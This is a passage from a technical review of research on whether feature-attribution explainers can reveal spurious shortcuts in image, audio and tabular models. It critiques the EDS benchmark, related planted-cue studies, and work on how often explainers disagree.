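The value of 0.996 needs some caution, because Adebayo and colleagues found an SSIM below 0.00023 for pairs of random images. A likely reason for the difference is the scale of the pixel values. The SSIM formula includes small constants that keep it stable when an image has little contrast. If the heatmap values are tiny, those constants dominate and almost any two heatmaps score close to 1. The comparison may therefore make SSIM look less sensitive than it can be. But if two research groups can get such different values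 for random images, the complaint about units is justified even among heatmaps, and the labels "weak", "moderate" and "high" similarity from one study cannot simply be applied to another.

The paper's description of the test contains two slips. First, the text says the ideal concept explainer falls short on pictures from the spurious class *with* the stripe. In the results, it scored 1.000 on those and 0.500 on the ones *without* the stripe, as its design implies. Second, the text says the normal model's influential examples match the picture in both class and stripe. Both kinds of model would then select the same examples for a striped picture from the spurious class, and the classifier could do no better than 0.5 on those pictures, but it scored 0.949. The normal model's examples presumably contained no stripes, as one would expect of a model trained on clean pictures.

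### How close the classifier came to the best possible score

Since the ideal explainers follow fixed rules, we can calculate the highest score any classifier could reach with them. The four groups of pictures count equally. For heatmaps, the best rule is to answer "spurious" if the stripe or its place is highlighted and "normal" otherwise. This rule is right for every normal model's heatmap and three-quarters of the spurious models' heatmaps, so the maximum is (1 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.875. For concepts, the best rule is to answer "spurious" if the output includes a stripe and "normal" otherwise. This rule is right for every normal model's output and half of the spurious models' outputs, so the maximum is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

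The classifier reached the maximum for concepts but only 0.823 for heatmaps, a shortfall larger than the reported uncertainty of 0.03. The measured advantage of heatmaps over concepts was therefore 0.073, while the true advantage was 0.125. The classifier must learn which of a heatmap's thousands of pixels matter, whereas the concept explanation has only two values. The EDS puts all explainers on one scale, but the result still depends on how easily the classifier learns from each type of explanation.

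Even with a perfect classifier, a higher score would not always mean a larger divergence. The ideal concept explainer identifies the kind of model with certainty when it reports a stripe, but leaves considerable doubt otherwise. It would score 0.75, with a divergence of 0.31 bits. An explainer whose every explanation pointed to the right kind of model with 80% probability would score higher, at 0.80, but its divergence would be lower, at 0.28 bits. Small differences in EDS therefore don't reliably show which explainer gives more information.

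### What a score near 0.5 means

Using a classifier to compare two sets of data is an older idea from statistics. A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets could come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) proposes using classifiers for this, partly because some existing tests produce values in units that are hard to interpret, which is also the complaint about CCM. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review, explains that the classifier's accuracy on held-out data should be close to chance if the distributions are the same, and higher if it can tell the two sets apart.

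This makes a high score strong evidence. If accuracy on unseen models is clearly above 0.5, the explanations must contain information that separates the two groups, however the classifier found it. A score near 0.5 is much weaker evidence. Cardozo and colleagues infer from it that the explainer very probably captures no information about the shortcut, and in discussing the random explainers they treat it as a sign of no information at all. **The score shows only that this classifier, with this training data, found none.**

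Two particular pixels in a set of heatmaps could always have the same sign if the model is spurious and opposite signs if it is normal, while each pixel on its own is positive half of the time. A classifier that used only one of these pixels would score 0.5, but one that compared the two would score 1. Real classifiers are more flexible than the one-pixel classifier, but they can still miss a pattern, particularly with only 140 models to learn from. The researchers built the random explainers to contain no information, but there is no such guarantee for a real explainer.

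Accuracy is also a rather insensitive measure. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that tests based on it can miss real differences, because accuracy only counts right and wrong answers and because some of the data must be held out for testing. If the two distributions are the same, accuracy on n independent test cases varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). For 1,000 cases this is 0.016, so chance alone would usually produce scores between 0.47 and 0.53.

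Each EDS test uses only 60 held-out models, and explanations from the same model are not independent. If all explanations from a model looked alike, the test would in effect have 60 cases, and chance alone could produce a score anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.63. That is the extreme case, and the researchers' averaging over five runs narrows the range if the runs use different models. Still, a score of 0.55 based on thousands of test explanations is less reliable than it would be if each explanation came from a separately trained model.

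## What did the benchmark experiments find, and was the shortcut really unknown?

With real explainers, Cardozo and colleagues obtained overall scores above 0.5 for every combination of explainer, artefact and dataset. They concluded that explanations often contain a lot of information about a model's shortcuts, but in a form that people frequently cannot see. The scores support the claim that the information is there, but they don't show that anyone could use it to find a shortcut nobody suspects, because each classifier was trained on 140 models labelled for the shortcut in question.

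### Simple pictures and three explainers

The dSprites collection contains small pictures of a white square, oval or heart on a black background. The 3dshapes collection contains colour pictures of a solid object, such as a cube or sphere, in a room with a coloured floor and walls. The researchers used reduced versions of both collections with each of the three artefacts: the corner square, the vertical stripe and the noise.

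They tested one explainer from each family. For heatmaps, they used integrated gradients, which scores pixel i of a picture x as

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient at pixel i along the path from x′ to x

where x′ is a starting image, usually black.

For influential examples, they used TracInCP. It estimates how much a training example z contributed to the prediction for a test picture z′ by checking whether the two would have pushed the model's parameters in the same direction during training:

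influence(z, z′) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′)

Here wₜ stands for the parameters at checkpoint t, ηₜ for the learning rate, and ∇ℓ for the gradient of the loss. TracInCP needs checkpoints, but it combines them into one explanation of the finished model and doesn't compare explanations from different stages of training.

For concepts, they used Concept Model Extraction (CME), which predicts the values of named concepts, such as the shape, from the network's internal activity.

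These were the overall scores, with 95% confidence intervals of up to 0.04 in each direction:

| Dataset and artefact | Integrated gradients | TracInCP | CME |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.831 | 0.881 | 0.707 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.744 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.675 | 0.595 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.996 | 0.867 | 0.720 |
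| 3dshapes, noise | 0.987 | 0.703 | 0.569 |

Influential examples came first on dSprites for all three artefacts, while heatmaps came first on 3dshapes, where they were almost perfect. With the square artefact, the score for influential examples fell from 0.887 on dSprites to 0.675 on 3dshapes. Because the ranking changed between two collections of simple shapes, it is little help to an engineer choosing an explainer for knee X-rays. On dSprites with noise, concepts scored slightly higher than heatmaps (0.744 and 0.717), although the paper describes concepts as consistently the worst of the three.

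The paper also gives K-SSD, CCM and FAM values for these explainers, to show that the older measures hide such differences. For influential examples, all nine values are identical to three decimal places in the two datasets, although the EDS values differ greatly. Someone probably copied one set of results into the wrong table, so these values cannot support any comparison.

### Heatmaps of pictures without the artefact

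The table gives the square artefact's scores separately for the four groups of pictures that make up each overall score.

| Dataset and explainer | Artefact's class, no artefact | Other classes, no artefact | Artefact's class, with artefact | Other classes, with artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, integrated gradients | 0.837 | 0.590 | 0.902 | 0.916 |
| dSprites, TracInCP | 0.937 | 0.860 | 0.891 | 0.887 |
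| dSprites, CME | 0.645 | 0.578 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| 3dshapes, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes, TracInCP | 0.817 | 0.615 | 0.696 | 0.682 |
| 3dshapes, CME | 0.532 | 0.562 | 0.651 | 0.628 |

The most surprising results are for pictures from other classes without the artefact, where the shape is not the one that the artefact accompanied in training. On 3dshapes, the classifier could still identify from a single heatmap of such a picture whether the model was spurious, with an accuracy of 1.00 for the square, 0.997 for the stripe and 0.984 for the noise. In the test with invented explainers, the ideal heatmap had scored only 0.492 on this group, because Cardozo and colleagues assumed that a spurious model would use such pictures the same way as a normal one. Real heatmaps therefore contained information that the researchers had not built into their ideal one.

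They add that the 3dshapes heatmaps show no obvious sign that a person could use. That is their own impression, since they ran no study with participants.

A likely explanation, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that the artefact affects even these pictures. A model that relies on the square can use the corner of every picture, because an empty corner is evidence against the artefact's class. Whether integrated gradients can show this depends on the background. In dSprites, an empty corner is black, so if the starting image is also black, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0 and the corner gets a score of 0, however much the model relies on it. In 3dshapes, the corner shows a coloured wall, so it can get a nonzero score.

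The dSprites results fit this account. For other classes, the heatmap score rises from 0.590 to 0.916 when the pictures contain the bright square. The account fits the noise artefact less easily because noise has no fixed location. Still, a model that detects noise may well respond to fine texture everywhere. One could test the account by deleting the corner from every heatmap and retraining the classifier. If accuracy on 3dshapes fell sharply, the information was in the corner, and a person who knew where to look might see it too.

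The concept scores are harder to explain. CME scored between 0.56 and 0.65 on this group across the two datasets, and Cardozo and colleagues see no clear reason why it should exceed 0.5. They suggest that a shortcut may change how a model represents features of unrelated classes. Some of their claims about the groups are too strong. They describe every group score as significantly above 0.5, but the lowest, 0.532 for CME on 3dshapes, exceeds 0.5 by less than the largest margin of error they report. They also say that scores were highest for the artefact's class without the artefact, but for dSprites heatmaps that class scored higher with the artefact in all three cases.

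### Who didn't know about the shortcut?

The paper's title refers to detecting "unknown" spurious correlations, but the shortcut is unknown only to the imagined user, who looks at an explanation without knowing which cue to expect. The classifier that takes this user's place in the experiments had been trained to detect the shortcut. For the square artefact, its training labels showed which models relied on the square, and the test used new models with the same square in the same corner. The paper comes close to acknowledging this when it attributes the 3dshapes result to a classifier with "sufficient prior knowledge".

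To train such a classifier, the engineer with the knee X-rays would need dozens of models that rely on the hospital tag, and she would have to know about the tag to make them. But then she could cover the tag and would not need the classifier.

The concept results depend on prior knowledge in another way. In discussing them, the paper refers to how well CME can recover the artefact's presence from a model's internal activity. This implies that someone had put the artefact on the list of concepts, which an engineer can't do for an unknown shortcut.

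Cardozo and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Adebayo and colleagues, but the two results are compatible. Participants in the earlier user study had no labelled spurious models to learn from. Explanations can differ reliably between two groups of models even when a person who sees explanations of only one model notices nothing wrong.

### Reliance or a trace of training?

A high EDS shows that the two groups' explanations differ, but the groups differ in more than their reliance on the artefact, because the researchers trained them differently. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, distinguishes cues that correlate with the label in the training data from the subset that the trained model relies on. An EDS classifier could succeed by detecting that a model's training data contained the artefact, even if it couldn't detect reliance.

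How serious this is depends on how the normal models were trained, and the main text of the EDS paper suggests two possibilities. Its overview figure shows one dataset with the artefact and one clean dataset. But its discussion of concepts describes normal models as having "learned to become invariant" to the artefact, which would make sense if the artefact appeared in all classes of their training data. The paper describes the training procedure only in a supplement.

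If the normal models were trained only on clean pictures, some of the scores are easy to explain without assuming that any model relied on the stripe. An explainer that returns training examples can return a striped picture only if the training data contained one, so a single striped picture would then be enough to identify a model as belonging to the spurious group. This could account for part of the success of influential examples, but not all of it, since they did not score close to 1.

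If the normal models were trained with the artefact on all classes, that giveaway disappears, but others remain. The artefact makes one class much easier to learn, so spurious models may be more confident or may learn less about that class's shape. A heatmap could even show confidence directly, because the scores from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the model's output for the picture and its output for the starting image. Unless the researchers rescaled the heatmaps, a classifier could recover some information about confidence by summing the pixels. A second classifier given only the models' outputs would show how much the explanations add, but the main results include no such comparison. The paper reports that the scores are robust to the choice of optimisation procedure and model architecture. That makes a quirk of one training setup a less likely explanation, but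 a difference in the training data would remain under every setup.

A useful control would be a third group of models trained with the artefact on a random half of every class, as Clark and colleagues did with their watermark. These models would be exposed to the artefact, but relying on it would not improve their predictions. If the EDS classifier labelled them as normal, it would be responding to reliance on the artefact, or at least to something that accompanies reliance. If it labelled them as spurious, it would be responding to exposure.

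Testing the claim about unknown shortcuts requires training the classifier on models with one artefact and testing it on models with another. High accuracy would mean that shortcuts leave some common sign in explanations, which an engineer could look for without knowing the cue. An accuracy of 0.5 would mean that the classifier had learned only what reliance on one particular artefact looks like. Cardozo and colleagues evaluated each artefact separately, so their results cannot distinguish between these possibilities. But they already had the models, and three artefacts give six pairs of training and test artefacts for each dataset. The pairs that combine noise with the square or the stripe would be the most informative, because the square and the stripe are both near the left edge, and a classifier that had only learned to examine that area might do well on both.

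### Coughs in happy speech

Three later studies planted cues in other ways, and two of them included a shortcut that a model learned in training. They provide some evidence about explainers, but none measures how well an explainer finds a shortcut that arose naturally. A planted cue can predict the label almost perfectly and be easy to locate. In the pneumonia data of Zech and colleagues, the hospital was associated with a higher chance of pneumonia but did not determine it, and most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital. There was also no correct heatmap or normal model to compare with.

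Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, planted coughs in IEMOCAP, a collection of emotional speech. They removed the silences from 40 recorded coughs and added one cough at a random point in each recording labelled "happy". A model trained on four recording sessions then sorted speech from a fifth session into happy, angry, sad and neutral. Its AUC for "happy" was 0.761 with the original recordings and 0.943 with the coughs. These figures measure the emotion model's performance, not the explainer's, and indicate that the model had learned to use the coughs.

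The explainer divided each recording into segments of a tenth of a second. It made 3,000 copies with random segments silenced, ran the emotion model on every copy, and trained a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) to predict the model's output from the list of silenced segments. It then scored each segment's importance by how much it mattered to the forest's predictions. The researchers had chosen this method because random forests did best on tasks where the important sounds were known, such as detecting the word "little" or counting drum kicks.

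The importance scores distinguished segments with a cough from those without one, with an average AUC of 0.92 across recordings. Bolaños and colleagues say such explanations would expose the problem to a developer who didn't know about it. This is plausible, because someone who plays the highlighted segments of several happy recordings will keep hearing coughs. But they didn't test it with listeners.

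They also do not report how highly the coughs ranked for the model trained without them, so there is no baseline for the 0.92. Their one published comparison suggests that the baseline may matter. In a happy recording with an added cough, the cough was the most important feature for the model trained with coughs. The model trained on the original recordings relied mainly on the word "great" and less on words such as "wonderful", but the cough had some importance there too. The researchers consider this reasonable, since an unfamiliar sound can affect a model's output even if the model has not learned to associate it with happiness.

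### A pixel the model never learned

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied that situation in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* They trained a network to tell circles from squares in small greyscale pictures. After training, they added a bright pixel to the top left corner of the pictures of squares. The pixel therefore matched the label in the test pictures, but the network could not have learned the connection. They also trained a text model to recognise sentences containing "apple" or "banana", then inserted an unrelated word, such as "peach", into 95% of those sentences at test time.

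The study calls the resulting fault *explanatory inversion*: the explanation follows the model's output instead of showing how the input led to it. Its measure combines two quantities. R is the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the model's output when the feature is perturbed. F, for faithfulness, is the average effect of masking each feature, weighted by the feature's attribution. The inversion score is

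IS = √((R² + (1 − F)²) / 2)

and higher values are worse. On the pictures, it rose for all four explainers when the pixel was added. Results are percentages:

| Explainer | Original test pictures | With the added pixel |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP (Shapley values) | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LIME (a simple model fitted around one input) | 53.8 | 62.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 44.0 | 54.4 |
| Occlusion (masking one part at a time) | 45.6 | 58.4 |

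The published heatmaps also show several methods shifting importance from the shape to the pixel. An engineer who saw this might report a shortcut the model had never learned.

The inversion score is a doubtful measure of such false alarms. If perturbing a feature changes the output a great deal, a good explanation should often change too, yet a high R counts against the explainer. F depends on the model as well as the explainer. A network that recognises a square from many pixels may hardly react when one of them is masked, which lowers F even for a perfect heatmap. The study's tests on tables of numbers are more direct, because the researchers knew which features mattered. For a small neural network, the similarity between the attributions and the true importance fell from between 88 and 91 out of 100 to between 83 and 87, a real but modest drop of 4 to 5 points.

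Some of the highlighted pixels may also not have been false alarms. Tan and colleagues say their design does not affect the model's predictions. But a network can respond to something it never saw in training, and a language model may well treat "peach" as similar to "apple". In that case, marking the new word would be correct. Bolaños and colleagues interpret the importance of the unfamiliar cough as a real effect on the model, whereas Tan and colleagues interpret the importance of the unfamiliar pixel as an explainer error. Removing the cue from each input and measuring the change in output would show which interpretation is correct. Even a real effect would not be evidence of a shortcut, because the model did not learn it from a correlation in the training data.

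Their proposed remedy, Reproduce-by-Poking, makes small changes to a feature that leave the prediction the same, and reduces the feature's score if its attribution fluctuates. On the pictures with the added pixel, it lowered the inversion score from 62.8 to 26.7 for SHAP, but only from 62.1 to 56.8 for LIME.

### A shortcut with no artefact to highlight

A tag, a cough and a bright pixel are all additions that a correct heatmap could mark. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) created a different kind of shortcut in *GridVQA-X*. Their models answer questions about coloured shapes on a grid, such as how many blue pentagons are to the left of the red circle. In one training set, blue pentagons also appear in other positions, so the model has to use the words "left of". In the other, every blue pentagon is to the left of the red circle, so counting all of them gives the correct answer.

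The researchers trained two models with the same architecture, one on each set. The second model answered every question correctly on pictures like those it was trained on, but only 49% on pictures with misplaced shapes. On crowded grids with misplaced shapes, it got between 0% and 6% of the counting questions about position right, while the first model got them all right. Both models correctly answered every question that asked only whether a kind of object (such as a red circle) was present or how many there were. These results gave the researchers unusually good evidence of what the second model was ignoring.

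The heatmap experiment again compared one explainer's results on different models, using the share of total importance that fell on the relevant objects. With the explainer MultiViz, the share was about 0.44 for both models. With MultiSHAP, which is based on Shapley values, it was 0.616 for the model that used position and 0.689 for the model with the shortcut, so the explanations looked better for the worse model. This may be partly because both models need to find the blue pentagons. The shortcut is to ignore the circle and the words "left of", so a user would have to notice that importance was missing there.

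Belsare and colleagues conclude that the explainers fail to distinguish the two models, which is too strong for MultiSHAP. Its averages do differ, although in a direction that would mislead a user. An EDS classifier could still use such a difference, because it learns from labelled examples which direction goes with the shortcut. MultiViz's averages are equal, but its heatmaps could differ in other ways. However, with only one model of each kind, a gap of 0.07 could come from the random starting values. If the 0.689 comes from the second model's own type of picture, the absence of misplaced pentagons could also have raised it.

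They also tested Emap, which estimates how much of a model's performance depends on combining the picture with the question. Its estimate for the shortcut model was about 60%, which the researchers call a hallucination. But counting blue pentagons does require both inputs, because the question specifies the colour and shape and the picture shows how many there are. Emap's figure may therefore be accurate but useless for finding the shortcut, since it doesn't show whether the model uses position. Their stronger evidence against Emap comes from the model that did use position. As the number of reference objects in a question rose from one to three, Emap's estimate for that model fell from 0.821 to 0.673, although the model had more spatial relations to take into account.

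## How often do explainers disagree when nothing is wrong?

An engineer with a single model can't compute an EDS, but she can run a second explainer and compare the results. If they differ, she needs to know how much explainers disagree about ordinary models to judge whether the mismatch is unusual.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen explainers disagree. The interviews didn't measure how large the disagreement usually is, so the researchers also compared six explainers on four datasets.

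### Six measures, one pair of explanations

They turned the interviewees' ideas of disagreement into six measures. Four use only the top k features, the k with the largest absolute scores. The other two use the order of all the features the user cares about.

As an invented example, suppose two explainers score the features of a rejected loan application. The first gives debts −0.5, income +0.4, age +0.2 and savings +0.1. The second gives income +0.6, debts −0.3, age −0.2 and savings +0.1. With k = 3, the measures come out as follows:

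| Measure | What it calculates | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that appears in both lists | 3/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appears in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appears in both lists at the same position | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 0/3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the full order, from −1 to 1 | 0.8 |
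| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 5/6 |

The same two explanations can agree perfectly on one measure and not at all on another, so a disagreement score means little unless you know which measure was used.

The agreement expected by chance also varies. If two explainers ranked d features at random, feature agreement on their top k would average k/d and rank agreement 1/d. One of the four datasets has seven features, and the researchers looked at the top five. Random rankings would average 0.71 for feature agreement and 0.14 for rank agreement on that dataset. Feature agreement could not fall below 0.6, because any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three.

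### Tables, text and images

Two of the datasets are tables. COMPAS has seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit has 20 facts about each of 1,000 loan applicants. The third dataset contains news sentences that a model sorts by topic. For the fourth, the researchers explained an image classifier's predictions for 1,449 photographs. The abstract mentions eight predictive models, but the paper describes only six types, from logistic regression to deep networks.

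The explainers were LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by sampling), the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, and Gradient×Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. On tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input with integrated gradients, but the two pairs strongly disagreed with each other. For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants, meaning that one explainer's ranking of the features was closer to the reverse of the other's than to the same order.

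These are some of the results for text and images. The last column gives the value that random rankings would produce, assuming sentences of 44 words, which is about the average length in the dataset.

| Data | Explainers | Measure | Result | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, by word | Most pairs | Rank agreement, top 11 | Below 0.1 | 0.02 |
| News, by word | Gradient, Gradient×Input | Feature agreement, top 11 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
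| News, by word | KernelSHAP and others | Rank correlation | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 |
| Images, by segment | LIME, KernelSHAP | Rank correlation | 0.90 | 0 |
| Images, by pixel | Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad | Rank correlation | 0.001 | 0 |

Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may get worse as the number of features grows. The random values support a more cautious reading. A rank agreement of 0.1 looks very low beside the values for a seven-feature table, but it is about four times what chance would give for 44 words. In the last row, however, the two methods' pixel rankings were practically unrelated.

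The researchers also suggest that disagreement on images depends on whether the features are segments or single pixels. That may be true, but their comparison also changes the explainers. LIME and KernelSHAP both remove segments and measure how the output changes, so they have more in common than most pairs of explainers.

Nobody tested these ordinary trained models for shortcuts, so the figures may well include some that rely on spurious cues. Measuring how often explainers disagree when nothing is wrong requires data whose structure the researchers know.

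### Baselines, scaling and rankings

Disagreement doesn't require a complicated model. Suppose the output is 3x₁ + x₂, the average of x₁ is 0, and the average of x₂ is 2. For the input (0.5, 2), three common ways to score the features give these results:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Contribution compared with zero | 1.5 | 2 |
| Contribution compared with the average | 1.5 | 0 |

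One method ranks the second feature second, the next ranks it first, and the last gives it no importance. The gradient measures sensitivity, whereas the other two methods measure how much the feature adds compared with a *baseline*, a reference input that stands for "no information".

Koenen and Wright (2024) argue in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that such differences account for most of the disagreement. They trained neural networks on data generated from known formulas with independent features, so no feature could be a spurious stand-in for another. They then calculated how closely each method's scores followed the feature's true contribution across 1,000 test cases.

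Preprocessing strongly affected how well the methods agreed. A common step is to scale each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This makes the average zero, so methods that use zero as a baseline measure the same thing as methods that use the average. Most methods agreed with each other and with the truth when features were scaled this way and each category of a categorical feature had its own yes-or-no column. Without scaling, the methods that implicitly use zero became less accurate and less stable, especially when a feature's effect was not a straight line. Numbering the categories 1, 2, 3 caused similar problems. For methods that let the user choose the baseline, setting it to the average corrected the problem.

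The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did badly throughout this test because neither measures a feature's contribution. But in another simulation, where only half of 20 features affected the outcome, both identified the relevant ones almost perfectly when the effects were linear. They disagree with other methods because they measure something different, and they may measure it well.

Comparing rankings adds to the apparent disagreement. In the example above, one baseline gives x₂ a score of x₂ and the other gives it x₂ − 2. These scores are perfectly correlated across inputs, but for a single input, subtracting 2 can move the feature from the top of the list to the bottom. Heatmaps and bar charts have the same weakness because they display the size of each score. When Koenen and Wright repeated the COMPAS comparison, the methods that don't use the plain gradient had highly correlated scores for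 each feature but ranked the features differently for individual defendants.

Changing the baseline can matter even when the explainer stays the same. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, tried six kinds of baseline with four explainers on five tables of real data. They replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and measured how much the model's performance fell. All four explainers were very sensitive to the baseline, and no baseline was best everywhere. Drawing values at random from each feature's range often worked barely better than a random baseline.

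Koenen and Wright conclude that explainers disagree mainly because they use different baselines. This holds for their simulations, which, as they acknowledge, left out correlated features and interactions between features. According to *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026), feature correlations and interactions are the two main sources of disagreement.

An interaction means that one feature's effect depends on another. In their example, the output includes the term 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is equally often 1 and −1. A method that considers x₁ on its own averages over both cases and gives x₁ a score of 0. A method that adds x₁ once all other features are known gives it a score of 3x₁x₂. The disagreement disappears when both methods are applied only to cases where x₂ is 1, because both then give 3x₁.

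Correlated features are a bigger problem for detecting shortcuts, because a spurious correlation is itself a correlation between features. Suppose a lesion and a hospital tag are each coded 1 when present and −1 when absent, with both values equally common and a correlation of 0.9 between the features. A normal model outputs the lesion's value. One explainer scores a feature by fixing its value, drawing the other feature from the whole dataset, and averaging the model's output. It gives a present tag 0. A second explainer draws the other feature only from cases that share the fixed value. It gives a present tag 0.9, because a lesion usually accompanies the tag. If a spurious model outputs the tag's value instead, the two explainers agree about the tag, but the first gives a present lesion 0 and the second gives it 0.9. The disagreement is equally large for both models because it comes from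 the correlation in the data.

### Visual explainers on four image collections

Image explainers also differ in the shapes they highlight. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani and Prasad, ICCV workshop, 2025) examined nine explainers of a single network on four image collections, covering birds, everyday objects, underwater scenes and gut polyps. Grad-CAM produces coarse blobs, LIME and KernelSHAP colour whole segments, and integrated gradients marks scattered pixels and edges. Heatmaps of these different types will differ in outline even when the methods respond to the same object.

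The researchers measured overlap as the area that both heatmaps highlight divided by the area that at least one of them highlights. The overlap between Grad-CAM and LIME on the everyday objects was often below 0.4. If the two highlighted areas are the same size, an overlap of 0.4 means that 57% of each area is shared. The paper reports similarly low overlap for other pairs but gives no pairwise figures for the other three collections. Overlap also depends on how much of each heatmap counts as highlighted. Two unrelated heatmaps that each cover half of the picture would have an expected overlap of about 0.33, so 0.4 would be close to chance. If each covered a tenth of the picture, the expected overlap would be about 0.05.

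Somani and Prasad treat agreement as a sign of stability and sharp disagreement as a warning of possible artefacts. They could have tested this on the pictures where some heatmaps highlighted the perch instead of the bird, or the dark edges of the photograph, but they don't report whether the explainers disagreed more on those pictures than on others. Their explainers overlapped so little on ordinary pictures that a warning based on disagreement alone would flag them constantly.

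### Removing the disagreement

In practice, people tend to treat disagreement as a nuisance. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. For each pair of explainers, Krishna's team had chosen the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation, yet in 68% of answers participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. In those cases, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option and Gradient×Input only 7.0%.

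About a third of the reasons participants gave for choosing one explanation over another concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched intuition better. Relying on intuition is risky when the model may be using an unknown shortcut. If one explainer highlights the lung and another highlights a hospital tag, an engineer who goes by intuition will trust the first and discard the explanation that could have exposed the problem. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreement in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and five had no way of resolving it.

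Averaging the explanations has a similar drawback. If one of five heatmaps gives the tag a score of 1 and the others give it 0, the average is 0.2. Somani and Prasad use a weighted average that favors heatmaps that are confident and overlap with the combined result. This improved the match with the outlines of birds and everyday objects, but not of underwater objects, where a single explainer scored 0.74 and the combination 0.55. For finding shortcuts, the weighting makes the drawback worse, because a heatmap that differs from the others receives less weight. *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus* (2023) tests several rules for combining explanations, but on artificial data whose relevant features the researchers already knew.

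A more ambitious approach changes the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, add a penalty for disagreement to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

The disagreement term combines the correlations between two explainers' raw scores and between their rankings. The setting λ controls how much agreement matters compared with accuracy. The published formula adds the correlations, which would reward disagreement, but agreement rose in the experiments, so this is presumably a mistake. Training adjusts the model's parameters by following gradients, so both explainers must be differentiable. The researchers used the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

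On a California housing dataset, the pairwise rank agreement between these two explainers rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, rose from 56% to 79%, where random rankings would give 50%. With λ at 0.5, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.2% on this dataset and by about one point or less on the other two.

The plain gradient and integrated gradients agreed well even before this training, although Krishna and colleagues had found that they disagreed strongly. One possible reason is that Schwarzschild and colleagues describe integrated gradients as an average gradient, while the usual version also multiplies by the distance from the baseline. Explainers with the same name may therefore calculate different things.

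The researchers worried that the training might produce agreement by making the explanations uninformative. To test this, they doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often an explanation's top five included at least one of them. Random rankings would do so in over 98% of cases.

| Dataset and explainer | Ordinary training | Consensus training |
|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, SmoothGrad | 43.1% | 0.1% |
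| Electricity, LIME | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Housing, LIME | 22.6% | 21.2% |
| Housing, SHAP | 8.7% | 20.4% |

The paper concludes that consensus training doesn't corrupt the explanations. On the bank and electricity data, the share of junk fell or stayed the same for all six explainers. On the housing data it rose for five of the six, mostly by very little, so the paper's summary of "no systematic increase" is slightly generous.

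### Can a model keep its shortcut while its explainers agree?

The junk test doesn't resolve this. Unlike a shortcut, a random feature can't help predict the label, so training doesn't push the model to use it.

The penalty does not depend on which features *should* matter. For example, a model might output 5 times the tag plus 0.1 times each medically relevant feature. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so the average gradient along any path equals the gradient at the input. The two explainers therefore agree perfectly and the penalty is as low as it can be, even though the model still depends almost entirely on the tag.

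Consensus training might encourage this kind of model. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that it made their networks closer to linear, and a nearly linear network can express a single cue with a simple effect more easily than a subtle pattern in the lungs. (Near-linearity alone wasn't enough to improve agreement, since another technique made the networks more linear without doing so.) This is speculation, and the paper has no experiment that tests it. One could test it by planting a tag, training models with several values of λ, and measuring how often adding the tag changes the prediction.

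High agreement therefore needs interpreting as much as low agreement does. In *AGRI-Fidelity*, Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a ventilation fan in recordings of chickens. Because the hum is always there, explainers or models may agree in highlighting it even though it has nothing to do with disease. Madabushi and colleagues recommend checking whether agreement exceeds chance.

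### What a detector would need

An engineer looking for a shortcut in one model needs to know how much the same explainers disagree about normal models of the same kind, given the same inputs, preprocessing and baselines. Chance is as poor a standard of comparison here as noise images were for CCM.

Suppose she has 19 normal models. For each of them and for her own model, she calculates the average rank correlation between two explainers over the same fixed set of X-rays. If hers is just another normal model, it is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks, so flagging it only when it shows the most disagreement gives a false positive rate of 5%. She has to choose the two explainers beforehand, because six explainers make 15 pairs, and if she tested every pair this way and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 54%.

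None of these studies provides such a distribution. Krishna and colleagues report standard errors across inputs, not across trained models. Schwarzschild and colleagues averaged over several training runs but didn't test whether their models were free of shortcuts.

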